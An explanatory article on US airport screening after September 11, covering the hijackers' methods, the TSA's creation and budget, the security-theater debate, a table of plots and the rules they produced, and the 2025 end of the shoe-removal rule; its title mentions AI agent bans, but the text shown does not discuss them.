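# Airport screening after September 11: security theater, rules aimed at the last plot, and the case of AI agent bans

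## The September 11 hijackings, the TSA and the charge of security theater

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a federal agency that Congress created two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is responsible for screening airline passengers and their bags in the United States. Many of its checkpoint rules respond to one particular plot, and critics have long called much of the system security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. Defenders reply that the rules close real gaps and deter attackers. The argument starts with the security failures of September 11, which involved more than knives.

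### How the hijackings worked

Nineteen men boarded four transcontinental flights at three airports. They flew two of the planes into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. The fourth, United 93, never reached its target, because passengers who had learned what happened to the other flights tried to take the plane back.

Purchase records and other evidence suggest that the September 11 hijackers' main weapons were knives with blades under four inches, according to *The Four Flights*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement. Many people remember the weapons as box cutters, but the statement cites only one report of them, from American 77. Callers on two flights also described mace or pepper spray, and callers on three described a bomb threat.

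The airlines' checkpoint guide explicitly permitted blades of that length, so the hijackers did not have to smuggle their knives. The airlines wrote the guide in cooperation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated aviation security. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the FAA allowed small knives because it did not consider them menacing, most local laws permitted them, and metal detectors could not find them without a large increase in sensitivity. The FAA had rejected a total knife ban in 1993 because it expected more false alarms and longer lines. When screeners did find a small knife, they usually gave it back. The rules already prohibited pepper spray, but it apparently got aboard anyway.

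A computer system for picking out risky passengers flagged nine of the nineteen hijackers. By 2001, the only consequence of being flagged was that the airline screened a passenger's checked luggage for explosives or held it until the passenger had boarded. The FAA had stopped requiring closer searches of flagged passengers' cabin bags in the late 1990s, mainly because of worries about discrimination and delay.

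An attacker could force the cockpit doors in use at the time, and keys were widely available. Investigators never established exactly how the hijackers got in. But the doors mattered less than what crews had learned to do. Under a doctrine called the Common Strategy, pilots and flight attendants were to go along with hijackers' demands, play for time, land, and leave the rest to the police or the military. This was sensible given the record. Over decades of hijackings, the longer one lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully, because hijackers generally wanted asylum or the release of prisoners and expected to live. When reinforced doors were discussed in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union's security committee said he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. The Commission agreed that under the Common Strategy a hardened door would have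 made little difference.

So a short blade was enough, because under the training nobody on board was supposed to fight. The plan relied on a mistaken belief about what hijackers want, and that belief ended the same morning. United 93 took off more than 25 minutes late, and by the time the hijackers attacked at 9:28, both towers had been hit. The people in the back found out and fought. The same plan seems unlikely to work a second time, with or without a rule about knives, though this can't be tested.

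### The agency that followed

Before the attacks, the FAA wrote the security rules and also had a mandate to promote the airline industry. The airlines ran the checkpoints, often through contractors. At Newark, for example, United owned the checkpoint and Argenbright Security operated it. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the 9/11 Commission that the airlines pushed hard to keep security costs down.

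The Aviation and Transportation Security Act of November 2001 created the TSA. Most people encounter the agency only at the airport, but its acting head told Congress that it is also responsible for air cargo, mass transit, railways, highways, shipping and pipelines (McNeill, 2025). In 2025 it screened 906.7 million people, 2.1 billion pieces of carry-on baggage and 480 million checked bags, according to *Oversight Hearing* (McNeill, 2026), testimony about the effects of a government shutdown. It works at more than 430 airports, and some 61,000 of its staff, about 95 percent, must keep working during a shutdown. KSL's *US screened record 3.13 million airline passengers on Sunday* (2025) reports that the agency's busiest day up to then was the Sunday after Thanksgiving.

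Congress gave the TSA $11.51 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). That is about $12.70 for every passenger screened in 2025, though the sum also covers the agency's work outside airports. The White House requested $11.49 billion for 2027. The department's testimony, from Mullin and Edgar (2026), puts the total request at $11.7 billion, of which $6.1 billion would still need funding after fees and other collections. The request would fund fewer federal screeners. The Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget* (2026) reports a planned reduction of 8,385 positions. The largest part of the plan is to extend private screening to all airports in the TSA's two smallest size classes.

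The TSA describes its security as a set of layers, successive barriers that an attacker has to get past. *Layers of Security*, a page from the agency's older website, lists intelligence work, watchlists, the checkpoint, random dog patrols, air marshals (armed officers who travel among the passengers) and pilots trained to carry guns, and mentions others without naming them. A 2008 TSA blog post, also titled *Layers of Security*, counts up to 20 layers for each passenger.

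The FAA already had layers of security in 2001, and if one failed, the next was supposed to catch the attacker. The 9/11 Commission found serious flaws in all four layers that bore on hijacking (intelligence, passenger prescreening, the checkpoint and security on board). The FAA's no-fly list, which named people airlines must not carry, had 12 names. None of the 33 air marshals was assigned to protect domestic flights.

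### Three different complaints

The phrase "security theater" comes from Bruce Schneier, a writer on security technology. *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks, and the guards who check photo ID in office lobbies, where nobody has explained what a photo ID proves. Popik's *Security Theater*, a collection of early uses, includes a 2007 example in which Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, applied the phrase to his own agency's ban on cigarette lighters, which was about to end.

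A feeling of safety can have value. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that the checkpoints of earlier decades did little to stop hijackers but kept many people flying who would otherwise have stayed home. Schneier does not dismiss the feeling either, but he would rather leaders produced it by visibly not panicking.

People use the phrase "security theater" for at least three complaints, and the evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to the others.

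Some security measures, such as an unloaded rifle, do not work even against the threat they target. Undercover testers can check whether a checkpoint fails in this way by trying to carry a simulated weapon past the officers.

Other measures work, but their benefits are too small to justify their burdens. The FAA took roughly this position on small knives in 1993, when it rejected a ban after weighing it against false alarms and congestion. Judging such a measure requires evidence about the money and time it takes and the number of lives it can plausibly save.

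A measure can also work well, without being too burdensome, against a method that attackers no longer use. A perfect search for box cutters would be an example if nobody can now take over a plane with one. Undercover tests can't show whether a measure has this problem, because they measure how often screeners find test blades and not whether anyone plans to bring a real one. That depends on how attackers choose their methods.

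Only the complaint that a measure does not work fits Schneier's definition. He uses the term more broadly in a December 2010 essay, one of the *Entries Tagged "security theater"* on his blog, where he describes the theater as measures "to prevent the previous attack while ignoring any threats of future attacks". This is the complaint that a measure targets a method attackers have abandoned. But they may have abandoned the method because of the measure, in which case dropping the measure would bring it back. A long run without attacks does not show whether the measure caused it.

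### Why one plot is not a pattern

A method-specific measure is a rule against the particular weapon or technique of a known plot, such as the ban on box cutters. A general measure works against many techniques, or protects something that every attacker of that kind has to reach. The reinforced cockpit door is general because anyone who wants to steer the plane, armed or not, needs the controls. But it does nothing about a bomb in the cabin, and it depends on the crew keeping it shut. Schneier argued in a 2010 essay that only two changes had made air travel safer since 2001, the stronger doors and passengers' new belief that they must fight.

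Schneier objects to method-specific measures because they generalize from too small a sample. A plot that has come to light reveals one choice by one group, out of hundreds of possible tactics and, in the United States alone, some five million commercial buildings besides the planes. A rule built on that choice helps only if the next group chooses the same way, and the next group can read the rules. If screeners concentrate on shoes and liquids, attackers can put solid explosives somewhere else. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier calls an overly specific scenario of this sort a "movie-plot threat", and he thinks the ones that really happened are the most misleading because they frighten people most. He would spend the money on investigation, intelligence and emergency response. British police used ordinary detective work to arrest the group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid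 explosives, and the same work would have served just as well against another target or another bomb.

This argument seems right about hiding places but less right about everything else. Schneier grants that planes are unusually attractive targets, since a small bomb can kill everyone on board. He also points out that the shoe bomber, the underwear bomber and whoever mailed bombs from Yemen all used the same explosive, PETN. A rule about shoes doesn't address that common element, but a method good at finding PETN anywhere on a passenger would have been relevant to both of the bombers who boarded planes.

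The TSA's answer is that no measure has to stand alone. Each layer, its web page claims, can stop an attack by itself, and "in combination their security value is multiplied". The 2008 blog post compares the layers to the numbers of a combination lock, all of which have to be right. There is real arithmetic behind this. If layer *i* stops an attacker with probability *p*ᵢ, and the layers fail independently of one another, the chance of getting past all of them is

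(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Four security layers that each stop half of the attackers who reach them would together let through one in sixteen, so showing that one layer misses many attackers does not show that the whole system is useless.

A security layer that stops almost nobody barely reduces an attacker's chances, however many other layers surround it. Schneier made this point in July 2011, after the TSA defended checking passengers' names against watchlists as one layer among many. A traveler with a computer and a printer could get around the check. Schneier wrote that all the money spent on it went to ensure that a terrorist with a workable plot would also need a computer.

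The bigger problem is the assumption that the layers are independent. The comparison to a combination lock leaves out an attacker who has studied the weak points, as the September 11 hijackers had. They rehearsed on domestic flights, as VOA reported from the Commission's hearings, and they reportedly had instructions to carry only what a checkpoint would not detect. The Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?* found within weeks of the attacks that the profiling system did not account for a suicide mission. The crews' training did not either. Because both layers relied on the same wrong assumption, multiplying their probabilities would have given a reassuring number that was badly wrong.

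The attempt to bomb a Detroit-bound airliner on Christmas Day 2009 gave both the TSA's critics and its defenders some evidence. According to PBS's *stopping terror layered security or security theater*, published soon afterwards, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab appears to have got past every layer of security except his fellow passengers. He flew from Amsterdam, so the TSA did not run the checkpoint he passed. But his bomb failed, and Schneier himself gives the checkpoint some credit for that, because the search for obvious guns and bombs had pushed bombers toward awkward detonators. Abdulmutallab spent twenty minutes in a lavatory with a syringe and only set his trousers on fire. The TSA has similarly argued on its blog that its standard is "not perfection, but material reduction of risk", and that stopping clumsy attackers counts. That is a fair point, but the screening Schneier credits is the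 kind that airports already had before September 2001 and that he wanted to keep.

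## How each plot produced its own rule, and why the rules stayed

Between 2001 and 2018, eight plots or warnings led to new American rules about what passengers may carry or how officers search them. Regulators responded this way before the TSA existed. After a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the FAA ordered US carriers in Europe and the Middle East to X-ray or search every checked bag and match it to a passenger on board. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA in 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that on September 10, the day before hijackers attacked with knives, her agency still saw explosives as the most dangerous threat to an airliner, according to Yamat (2026), in *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*.

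### Eight plots and their rules

Most of the dates below come from TSA's *Timeline* and from an older TSA chronology that ends in 2010. The delay is the time from the attack, or from the arrests if police stopped the plot first, to the start of the rule. The column on reuse includes only attempts that became public.

| Plot | Method | What stopped it | Rule that followed | Delay | Did a later plot reuse the method? | Rule today |
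|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001, United States | Short knives, used to seize four planes | Nothing on three planes; passengers on the fourth | Ban on knives and box cutters in the cabin | Almost none | In part: a man with sharpened wooden stakes tried to seize a Qantas flight in 2003 | In force, but small scissors and tools allowed since December 2005 |
| December 22, 2001, Paris to Miami | Explosives in shoes | The fuse would not light; passengers and crew overpowered the bomber | Random shoe checks, then shoe removal for everyone | 1 day; over 4½ years | None known | Removal ended in July 2025 |
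| August 24, 2004, Russia | Explosives worn under clothing on two planes | Nothing; 90 people died | Coats off, more pat-downs and explosives swabs | 4 weeks | Yes, in 2009 | Coats still come off in standard lanes; TSA narrowed the pat-downs in December 2004 |
| August 10, 2006 (arrests), Britain to North America | Liquid explosives in drink bottles | British police | Ban on all liquids, then the limit on container size | Same day; 6½ weeks | None known | Size limit in force |
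| December 25, 2009, Amsterdam to Detroit | Explosives in underwear | The bomb failed; passengers and crew intervened | Body scanners in large numbers, then new pat-downs | About 3 months; 11 months | Yes: officials seized a similar device, as the FBI reported in May 2012 | In force |
| October 2010, Yemen to the United States | Explosives in printer cartridges sent as cargo | A tip, then British and Emirati authorities | No cargo from Yemen; no large cartridges in passengers' bags | Days | None known | No known repeal of the cartridge ban |
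| February 2, 2016, Somalia, and later intelligence | Bomb in a laptop | Nothing, but the plane landed and only the bomber died | Large electronics barred from the cabin on flights from ten airports | 13 months | None known since the ban | Lifted in July 2017; closer screening replaced it |
| July 2017, Sydney | Bomb in a meat grinder | The bag never got on the plane; police made arrests | Extra screening of large amounts of powder on flights from abroad | 11 months | None known | In force |

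The delay between a plot and its rule depended mostly on what the rule required. Screeners already had X-ray machines and bins, so officials could ban knives or liquids within hours. The scanners took longer because somebody had to buy and install them. The shoe rule is an odd case because it became compulsory in August 2006, after the arrests over a plot that involved bottles.

No checkpoint caught any of the eight. Passengers and crew, police, intelligence services and bad bomb-making did the work when anything did.

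### Bombs under clothing, in cargo and in laptops

The Russian bombings matter most for judging the pattern because their method was used again. Investigators found that the two women had worn the explosives on their torsos, according to The Washington Times (2004), and a TSA spokesman told the paper that American metal detectors would miss that type of explosive. CBS News' *New Airport Security Rules* reported that X-ray machines for cabin bags could not detect plastic explosives either. The Los Angeles Times' *Downed Russian Jets Raise Security Concerns in U.S* (2004) found that officials had already identified the gap but not closed it, and that some people in the administration and Congress were reluctant to add hundreds of millions of dollars to a $5 billion aviation security budget.

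So the agency began with cheap measures. It told all passengers to take off their coats for X-ray, let officers pat down more people, and used explosives trace detectors, which find residue on a swab, to check passengers chosen for a second search. The announcement from TSA (2004) cites a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and doesn't mention Russia, but a later TSA page cites the Russian bombings as a reason for extra searches of loose clothing.

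Hundreds of passengers complained about the pat-downs, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Airport Patdown Procedures Modified*. By late December, the TSA allowed officers to pat down the breast area only if a handheld metal detector went off or the clothing had an irregular outline, according to TravelMole's *Pat-down put down* (2004). The search now depended partly on a metal detector, even though the TSA had expanded it because metal detectors miss plastic explosives.

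Five years later Abdulmutallab boarded in Amsterdam with plastic explosives in his underwear. Metal detectors still could not find them. The TSA was already testing full-body scanners at some American airports, and Yamat writes that the attempt persuaded officials to move faster. Formal installation began in March 2010, and about 500 machines were in place by the end of the year. These scanners can detect any object under clothing, metal or not, so they are a fairly general measure, even though one plot sped up their adoption. Bombs meant to be worn under clothing turned up in 2004, 2009 and 2012, so it is hard to dismiss the scanners as a defense against a method nobody would use again. If anything, officials should have acted before the second attempt.

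The Christmas attempt also produced some much sillier rules. Schneier noted within days that passengers on international flights could not use the lavatory in the last 90 minutes. The rule closely followed the plot, since Abdulmutallab had prepared his bomb in a lavatory near the end of the flight, but an attacker could have gone earlier. In April 2010 the TSA replaced its emergency measures for flights from abroad with a new set.

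The printer bombs traveled as freight on two cargo planes. The United States suspended cargo from Yemen and also barred passengers from carrying printer cartridges, though no passenger had tried to bring a bomb aboard in one. The ban left out the common cartridges for desktop inkjet printers, according to Truthout's *Bare Feet to Patdowns*. The ban had some logic, since a bomb disguised well enough to get into the freight system might also get through in a suitcase. But the plotters had used a gap in cargo security. Two months earlier the TSA had met a legal requirement to screen all cargo on domestic passenger planes, but the requirement didn't cover cargo aircraft flying in from abroad.

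The laptop ban of March 2017 moved the suspected weapon from the cabin to the hold. Passengers on direct flights to the United States from ten airports in the Middle East, Turkey and North Africa had to check electronics larger than a phone. American officials cited intelligence about bombs in electronic devices, and in February 2016 a laptop bomb had blown a hole in a Daallo Airlines plane after takeoff from Mogadishu. Moving laptops to the hold makes sense if those airports screened checked bags better than cabin bags, or if a bomber needs to place the device against the cabin wall. But a bomb with a timer also works in the hold, as one did over Lockerbie, and the crew can't easily reach a battery fire there.

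This was also the shortest-lived of the eight rules, at about four months. An airport could get off the list by adopting tighter screening, and all ten had done so by late July. It probably helped that the rule included a way out and that the airlines losing business had a strong reason to use it. Also in July, the TSA began telling domestic passengers in standard lanes to put all electronics larger than a phone in separate bins.

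The powder rule dates from June 30, 2018. Passengers flying to the United States with more than 350 milliliters of powder in a cabin bag, about a soda can's worth, may face extra screening, and officers can refuse powder that they cannot clear. Press reports linked the rule to the Sydney plot, in which a man had tried to get a bomb hidden in a meat grinder onto an Etihad flight. The rule covers a class of material, so it is broader than the cartridge ban and harder to avoid by choosing a different household object.

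### Rules that ended, and attacks that led to none

If every plot produced a rule and no rule ever ended, the politics would be easy to explain. The record is messier.

From December 22, 2005, passengers could again carry scissors with blades up to four inches long and tools up to seven inches long. Knives and box cutters stayed banned. Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, argued that screeners were opening bags to remove things that posed little risk when they should be looking for bombs. Such items made up about a quarter of the millions of things confiscated each year (WUSF, 2005). According to AviationPros' *TSA defends move to allow sharp tools at Senate hearing*, Hawley told senators that the list of permitted things a person could turn into a weapon was "almost limitless", and mentioned pens, keys, belts and bare hands.

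The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found little evidence for his case. According to its report *Aviation Security* (2007), officers found about 1.8 million sharp objects other than knives and box cutters in six months of 2005, but each spent on average less than 1 percent of their time, or about one minute a day, searching for them. The GAO doubted that the change had freed much time. It could not tell whether officers had become better at finding explosives, because the TSA had changed other procedures at around the same time. Nine of the 13 industry representatives and experts it interviewed still supported the change, because they thought small scissors posed no risk to the aircraft.

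Hawley had a better argument, about attention. He later wrote that when TSA testers put dummy bomb parts near lighters in bags, officers caught the lighters and missed the bomb parts. This is only an anecdote, since he gives no numbers, but officers could spend just one minute a day searching and still have a strong habit of looking for the wrong thing.

Richard Reid, the shoe bomber, tried to light his fuse with matches, and members of Congress thought a lighter might have worked. Three years after his attempt, a law of December 2004 required the TSA to ban butane lighters, and the agency extended the ban to all common lighters in March 2005. It lifted the ban on common lighters in 2007. Passengers may still bring a book of matches into the cabin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*.

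An attempt to allow small knives failed. In March 2013 John Pistole, Hawley's successor, announced that passengers could soon carry folding knives with blades shorter than 2.36 inches, along with golf clubs, souvenir bats and other sports equipment. Box cutters would have stayed banned. Lowy (2013) reported in *TSA* that the change would have matched international standards. Flight attendants' unions objected at once, and one collected signatures from 140 members of Congress. Relatives of flight attendants killed on September 11 wrote letters of protest. Pistole postponed the change days before it was due to start on April 25, defended it again in a speech on June 2, and dropped it on June 5.

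In March, Pistole had said that allowing knives would let officers concentrate on bigger threats, but in June he said that dropping the plan would let the agency concentrate on other priorities, according to HeraldNet's *TSA drops plan to allow small knives on planes*. The threat from a pocket knife was presumably the same as in March, but opposition to the plan had grown.

The opponents also had a rational case. In Hawley's view, the TSA exists to prevent a catastrophe, not to keep every passenger from harm. By that standard, a locked cockpit door is enough to justify allowing small knives. But the door protects the pilots and the people on the ground, while flight attendants work on the other side of it. People will therefore judge the same facts differently depending on whether they ask if a small knife can bring down a plane or if it can kill a flight attendant. House Homeland Security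 Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on TSA Announcement Keeping Knives Prohibited Onboard Planes* (2013) also complained that the TSA had not consulted the people affected before its announcement.

Officials don't always respond to a new threat with a ban. In October 2007, after intelligence that terrorists might use remote controls to set off bombs, the TSA trained officers to inspect remote controls more closely but let passengers keep them.

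The shoe, underwear and printer bombs killed nobody, yet some later attacks that killed dozens or hundreds of people led to no comparable checkpoint rule. On October 31, 2015, Metrojet Flight 9268 broke up over the Sinai peninsula after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 224 people on board. Russia concluded that a bomb had destroyed it, and suspicion fell on someone who worked at the airport. In March 2016 suicide bombers killed 32 people in the departure hall of Brussels Airport and, the same morning, at a metro station. Three months later attackers with guns and explosives killed more than 40 people at Istanbul's Atatürk Airport.

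One explanation is that these attacks involved no passenger's belonging that officials could ban. Taking toiletries from passengers does not stop a baggage handler with a bomb. A checkpoint at the terminal door moves the crowd outside, and Atatürk Airport already screened people at the entrance when it was attacked. Governments did respond in other ways. Russia suspended flights to Egypt, and an American law of October 2018 expanded the use of dogs and dealt with security in the public parts of airports. But rules that every traveler has to obey seem to follow plots in which the weapon was something a traveler carried. The number of deaths and the likelihood of a repeat seem to matter less.

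### Fear, visible action and blame

After an attack, people worry that it will happen again, and for a few days or weeks this is often reasonable. In an August 2006 essay quoted on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Schneier argued that a few plotters still at large might try to carry out the attack before the police reached them, so the extreme measures seemed prudent, but "only temporarily".

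The fear outlasts that danger. When an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. It can lead people to demand much the same protection against a one-in-a-million chance of a bomb on board as against a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Mueller and Stewart (2014) note in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that three days after the underwear bomb, a PBS NewsHour presenter mentioned that American airliners had seen one terrorist incident for every 16.5 million flights over the previous decade. Neither she nor her three expert guests returned to the figure. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, put a passenger's chance of dying in a terrorist attack on a given flight at about 1 in 90 million. They estimate the risk of cancer from one pass through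 an X-ray body scanner at about 1 in 60 million, which is higher, and the head of the TSA had called that risk acceptable. The 1 in 90 million figure describes flying with security in place, so it can't show what the risk would be without the scanner, and this weakens the comparison. Still, officials who accept one tiny risk should explain why another demands action almost regardless of expense, and Mueller and Stewart found no official who had compared the two.

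Officials also have to be seen to act, which explains why they want a new rule but not why the rule so often copies the plot. As Mueller and Stewart point out, a public demand to "do something" doesn't specifically require people to take off their shoes. Officials may copy the plot partly because people easily understand the resulting rule. A passenger who has watched the news knows why an officer is looking at shoes, and a reporter can describe the new measure in a sentence. Schneier considers an extra Arabic translator or a better-funded police unit more useful, but nobody at the airport can see either.

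Removing a rule is politically riskier than adding one. James Fallows, a journalist whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observed that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that they did not go far enough. A politician who wants less security can never be proved right. Schneier, in *Hawley Channels His Inner Schneier*, imagines TSA managers allowing box cutters. Even if they are right, opponents can accuse them of not taking terrorism seriously, and if they are wrong, their careers are over.

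The incentive is simple enough to write down. An official who thinks only of personal consequences will drop a rule if

*g* > *qL*,

where *g* is the credit for dropping it, *L* is the personal cost of taking the blame for an attack, and *q* is the chance that an attack comes which people will blame on the change. Two things make this hard to satisfy. The credit is tiny, because the benefit is spread so thinly. Saving every passenger ten seconds would have freed about 2.5 million hours at the 2025 passenger count, but hardly anyone would have noticed ten seconds. And *q* includes attacks that the old rule would not have stopped. If somebody had stabbed a flight attendant in 2014 with a knife of any size, Pistole would have had a hard time explaining that his change concerned only blades under 2.36 inches.

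Hawley (2012) confirms much of this from the inside in *Why Airport Security Is Broken*, an essay for the Wall Street Journal. He writes that he wanted officers to spend less time on low-risk objects, "but politics intervened at every turn". Allowing knives and box cutters again was too emotionally charged for the public, he says, even though reinforced doors and alert passengers had greatly reduced the danger from them. He proposes ending the banned list except for weapons that can kill many people quickly, such as guns, toxins and explosives, because a published list also shows terrorists what to avoid. He thinks each measure has a reason and some value, but that together they show an agency that "always finds itself fighting the last war".

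The essay deserves some doubt. Hawley calls the lighter ban untouchable because Congress had imposed it, but common lighters came off the list in 2007, while he ran the agency. He also published the essay three years after leaving office, and Schneier says he had argued quite differently in an online debate the month before and in a 2007 interview. The timing does fit the theory, since a former official has much less to lose.

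Officials may also overestimate the penalty for loosening rules. Mueller and Stewart list about a dozen ways in which American airport security has loosened since 2001, nearly all without an outcry. Airlines stopped asking passengers whether they had packed their own bags. Passengers flying to Washington's Reagan National Airport no longer have to stay seated for the last half hour. An orange alert from the 2006 liquids plot stayed in place at airports until 2011, when the government scrapped the color-coded system, and few people protested. PreCheck, the TSA program that gives vetted travelers lighter screening, arguably lowers security for a large share of passengers, but the only people who made a fuss about it were those who wanted to join.

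Most of these rules had no defenders, which is probably why they could be repealed so quietly. The knife ban was different because a union, members of Congress and bereaved families defended it, and knives had an obvious connection to September 11. Flight attendants had also opposed relaxing the ban on scissors, but lost. In 2005 the TSA left every knife on the banned list. An internal working group had also reviewed the list item by item, and according to GAO, one of its four criteria was whether permitting an item would cause passengers and crew significant concern. That criterion seems sensible for finding out which rules can be repealed, though it is a poor measure of danger.

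### The defense of reassurance

Schneier himself has partly defended such measures. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) begins with the electronic ankle tags that a hospital put on newborn babies to prevent abductions. The United States had recorded about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or about one for every 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. The tags were hard to justify as protection, but they let mothers relax when doctors repeatedly took their babies away for tests.

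He argues that security is a feeling as well as a fact, and that people can feel more or less safe than they are. When people are more frightened than the danger warrants, a measure that only calms them brings their feelings closer to the facts, and they make better decisions. He gives tamper-resistant packaging on medicines as another example. Anyone with a syringe can defeat it, but it calmed an exaggerated fear of poisoning in the 1980s. He also thinks the National Guard troops with empty guns, his standard example of security theater, were "probably the right thing to do" in the autumn of 2001, because jittery people needed to hear that they could fly.

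Schneier adds that a hospital may need the tags in case it is sued. After an abduction, a jury will hear a weeping mother testify, and statistics will not help the defense much. A TSA administrator who keeps the ban on pocket knives is in nearly the same position.

Schneier states the main limit of this defense, which is that theater takes money, time and freedom, and most of the time these losses far outweigh the benefit. It can also leave people feeling safer than they are. Reassurance is worth most in the weeks after an attack, when the gap between fear and danger is widest, but the rules in the table lasted longer, and it is hard to see whom the shoe rule still comforted in its nineteenth year. Some measures also fail to reassure people. Pat-downs did not comfort the women who complained about them in 2004, and Hawley thought that relations between the TSA and the public had become too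 poisonous to last. The Technology Liberation Front objects that confiscating toenail clippers exaggerates the threat and thereby helps the terrorists. A visible precaution can remind people of a danger as easily as it can soothe them, and neither side offers data on which of these happens.

### Plots that leave no trace

The most serious objection to this table is that it has no row for attacks that a rule deterred. The observation that no checkpoint caught any of the eight plots has the same problem, because checkpoints may prevent attacks mostly by discouraging people from attempting them. One would therefore expect "None known" in the reuse column whether a rule was pointless or completely successful.

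Critics find this argument maddening because no evidence could count against it. In *Harms of Post-9/11 Airline Security*, Schneier quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who summed up Hawley's best arguments in his 2012 debate with Schneier as saying that somebody somewhere did something bad, and the TSA would have caught him if he had tried it on them.

Deterred plots can still leave some evidence, though, because informants talk and governments seize devices. Hawley says that he took office determined to let people keep their shoes on, but changed his mind because the TSA had received intelligence for years about improved shoe bombs with no metal parts. If so, the rule was a response to current work by bomb-makers as well as to Reid. That is a serious reply to the charge that the rule was aimed only at the last plot, but outsiders can't check it. The same intelligence also weakens the case that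 screening deterred shoe bombs, because bomb-makers who kept improving them while American airports were screening shoes had evidently not given up on them.

A better test is to remove a rule and see what happens. Small scissors are the longest such trial. When the GAO looked at the first 14 months or so, it found no reported incident with scissors or tools, but it called the effect on security uncertain because the absence of an event does not rule out a future one. A little arithmetic shows how right this was. If attacks of some kind arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

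e^(−*λT*).

This probability falls to 5 percent when *λT* is about 3, so *T* years without an attack rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/*T* a year. Fourteen months without an attack could not rule out a rate of two a year. Nobody has hijacked an American airliner with scissors in the nearly 21 years since the change, and even that rules out only rates above roughly one every seven years.

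The quiet period after the scissors ban ended makes it hard to believe that the ban was stopping many hijackers, and the reinforced cockpit door is an independent reason to doubt it. But for rarer threats, such as a shoe bomb, we would learn very little from a quiet decade after a rule ended. Officials deciding whether to restore the rule will have to judge how the weapon works and who might want to use it.

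## Shoe removal, 2001 to 2026

Richard Reid, a British member of al-Qaeda, boarded an American Airlines flight from Paris to Miami on December 22, 2001, with explosives in his shoes. In flight, he tried to light them with matches. According to View from the Wing, a travel blog, flight attendants and passengers noticed smoke and a smell of sulfur and overpowered him, and the plane diverted to Boston. FBI bomb technicians concluded that the fuse was too damp to light because Reid had walked in the rain and sweated. He received several life sentences.

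Reid boarded in France, so screeners at American airports could not have found the bomb. Airports in the United States still began random shoe checks the next day. The TSA did not make everyone take their shoes off until August 2006, when it cited "a continuing threat", according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*. The compulsory rule looks like an immediate reaction to Reid's attempt, and Axios first dated it to 2001 before correcting its article.

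If Hawley's intelligence about metal-free shoe bombs was good, the rule made sense. Passengers at the time walked through metal detectors, but a shoe on the belt went through the X-ray machine, where an officer could at least look inside it.

From 2013, members of PreCheck could keep their shoes on. Membership costs about $78 for five years, and members wait less than ten minutes on average. The TSA based the exemption on its judgment of the members themselves. As far as anyone outside the agency knows, it had no better way of examining their shoes than anyone else's. For the next twelve years, a traveler who could pass the vetting could avoid the rule.

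### The end of the rule and the classified audit

On July 8, 2025, Kristi Noem, then head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the TSA, announced that all passengers could keep their shoes on, effective immediately. She said screening technology had "changed dramatically" and the checkpoint was part of a multilayered approach. She also wanted faster lines for the World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. The department promised the change would "increase hospitality for travelers", according to a CBS report carried by WTOP. Noem expected it to "drastically decrease" waiting times, as quoted in Fox News' *Dem lawmaker calls for TSA to bring back shoes-off airport security policy*.

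Most travelers never missed their pocket knives, but everyone in a standard lane noticed the shoe rule, so an official who ended it could expect plenty of political credit. Even the Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, a hostile account, describes the change as Noem's most popular initiative.

CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* cites a source briefed on the decision who said nobody had directly consulted the TSA before the announcement. In IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, DHS and TSA spokespeople say the decision came from careful risk checks, some of them under previous administrations. Both accounts could be true. Some airports had tried shoe scanners in earlier years, so the TSA may have long studied the idea without having a say in when to act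 on it.

After the announcement, auditors from the department's inspector general's office ran covert tests at checkpoints. On August 26, seven weeks after the rule ended, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem a Seven-Day Letter, a rare notice that a finding needed quick correction.

The department responded by restricting who could see it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on internal correspondence, reports that a key finding was classified Top Secret and that only 13 people could see it: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven DHS employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. Nobody from the TSA's leadership was on the list, and Cuffari wrote that his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the project with the agency since September 18.

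Cuffari issued the final report on November 1. The department had 90 days, until January 30, 2026, to say whether it agreed and what it planned to do. It missed the deadline. The inspector general's office sent letters in December, February and March and got no answer. Noem told lawmakers under oath that her department had carried out "all of the recommendations". In a March 4 memo, Cuffari told Ha Nguyen McNeill, then the TSA's acting head, that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

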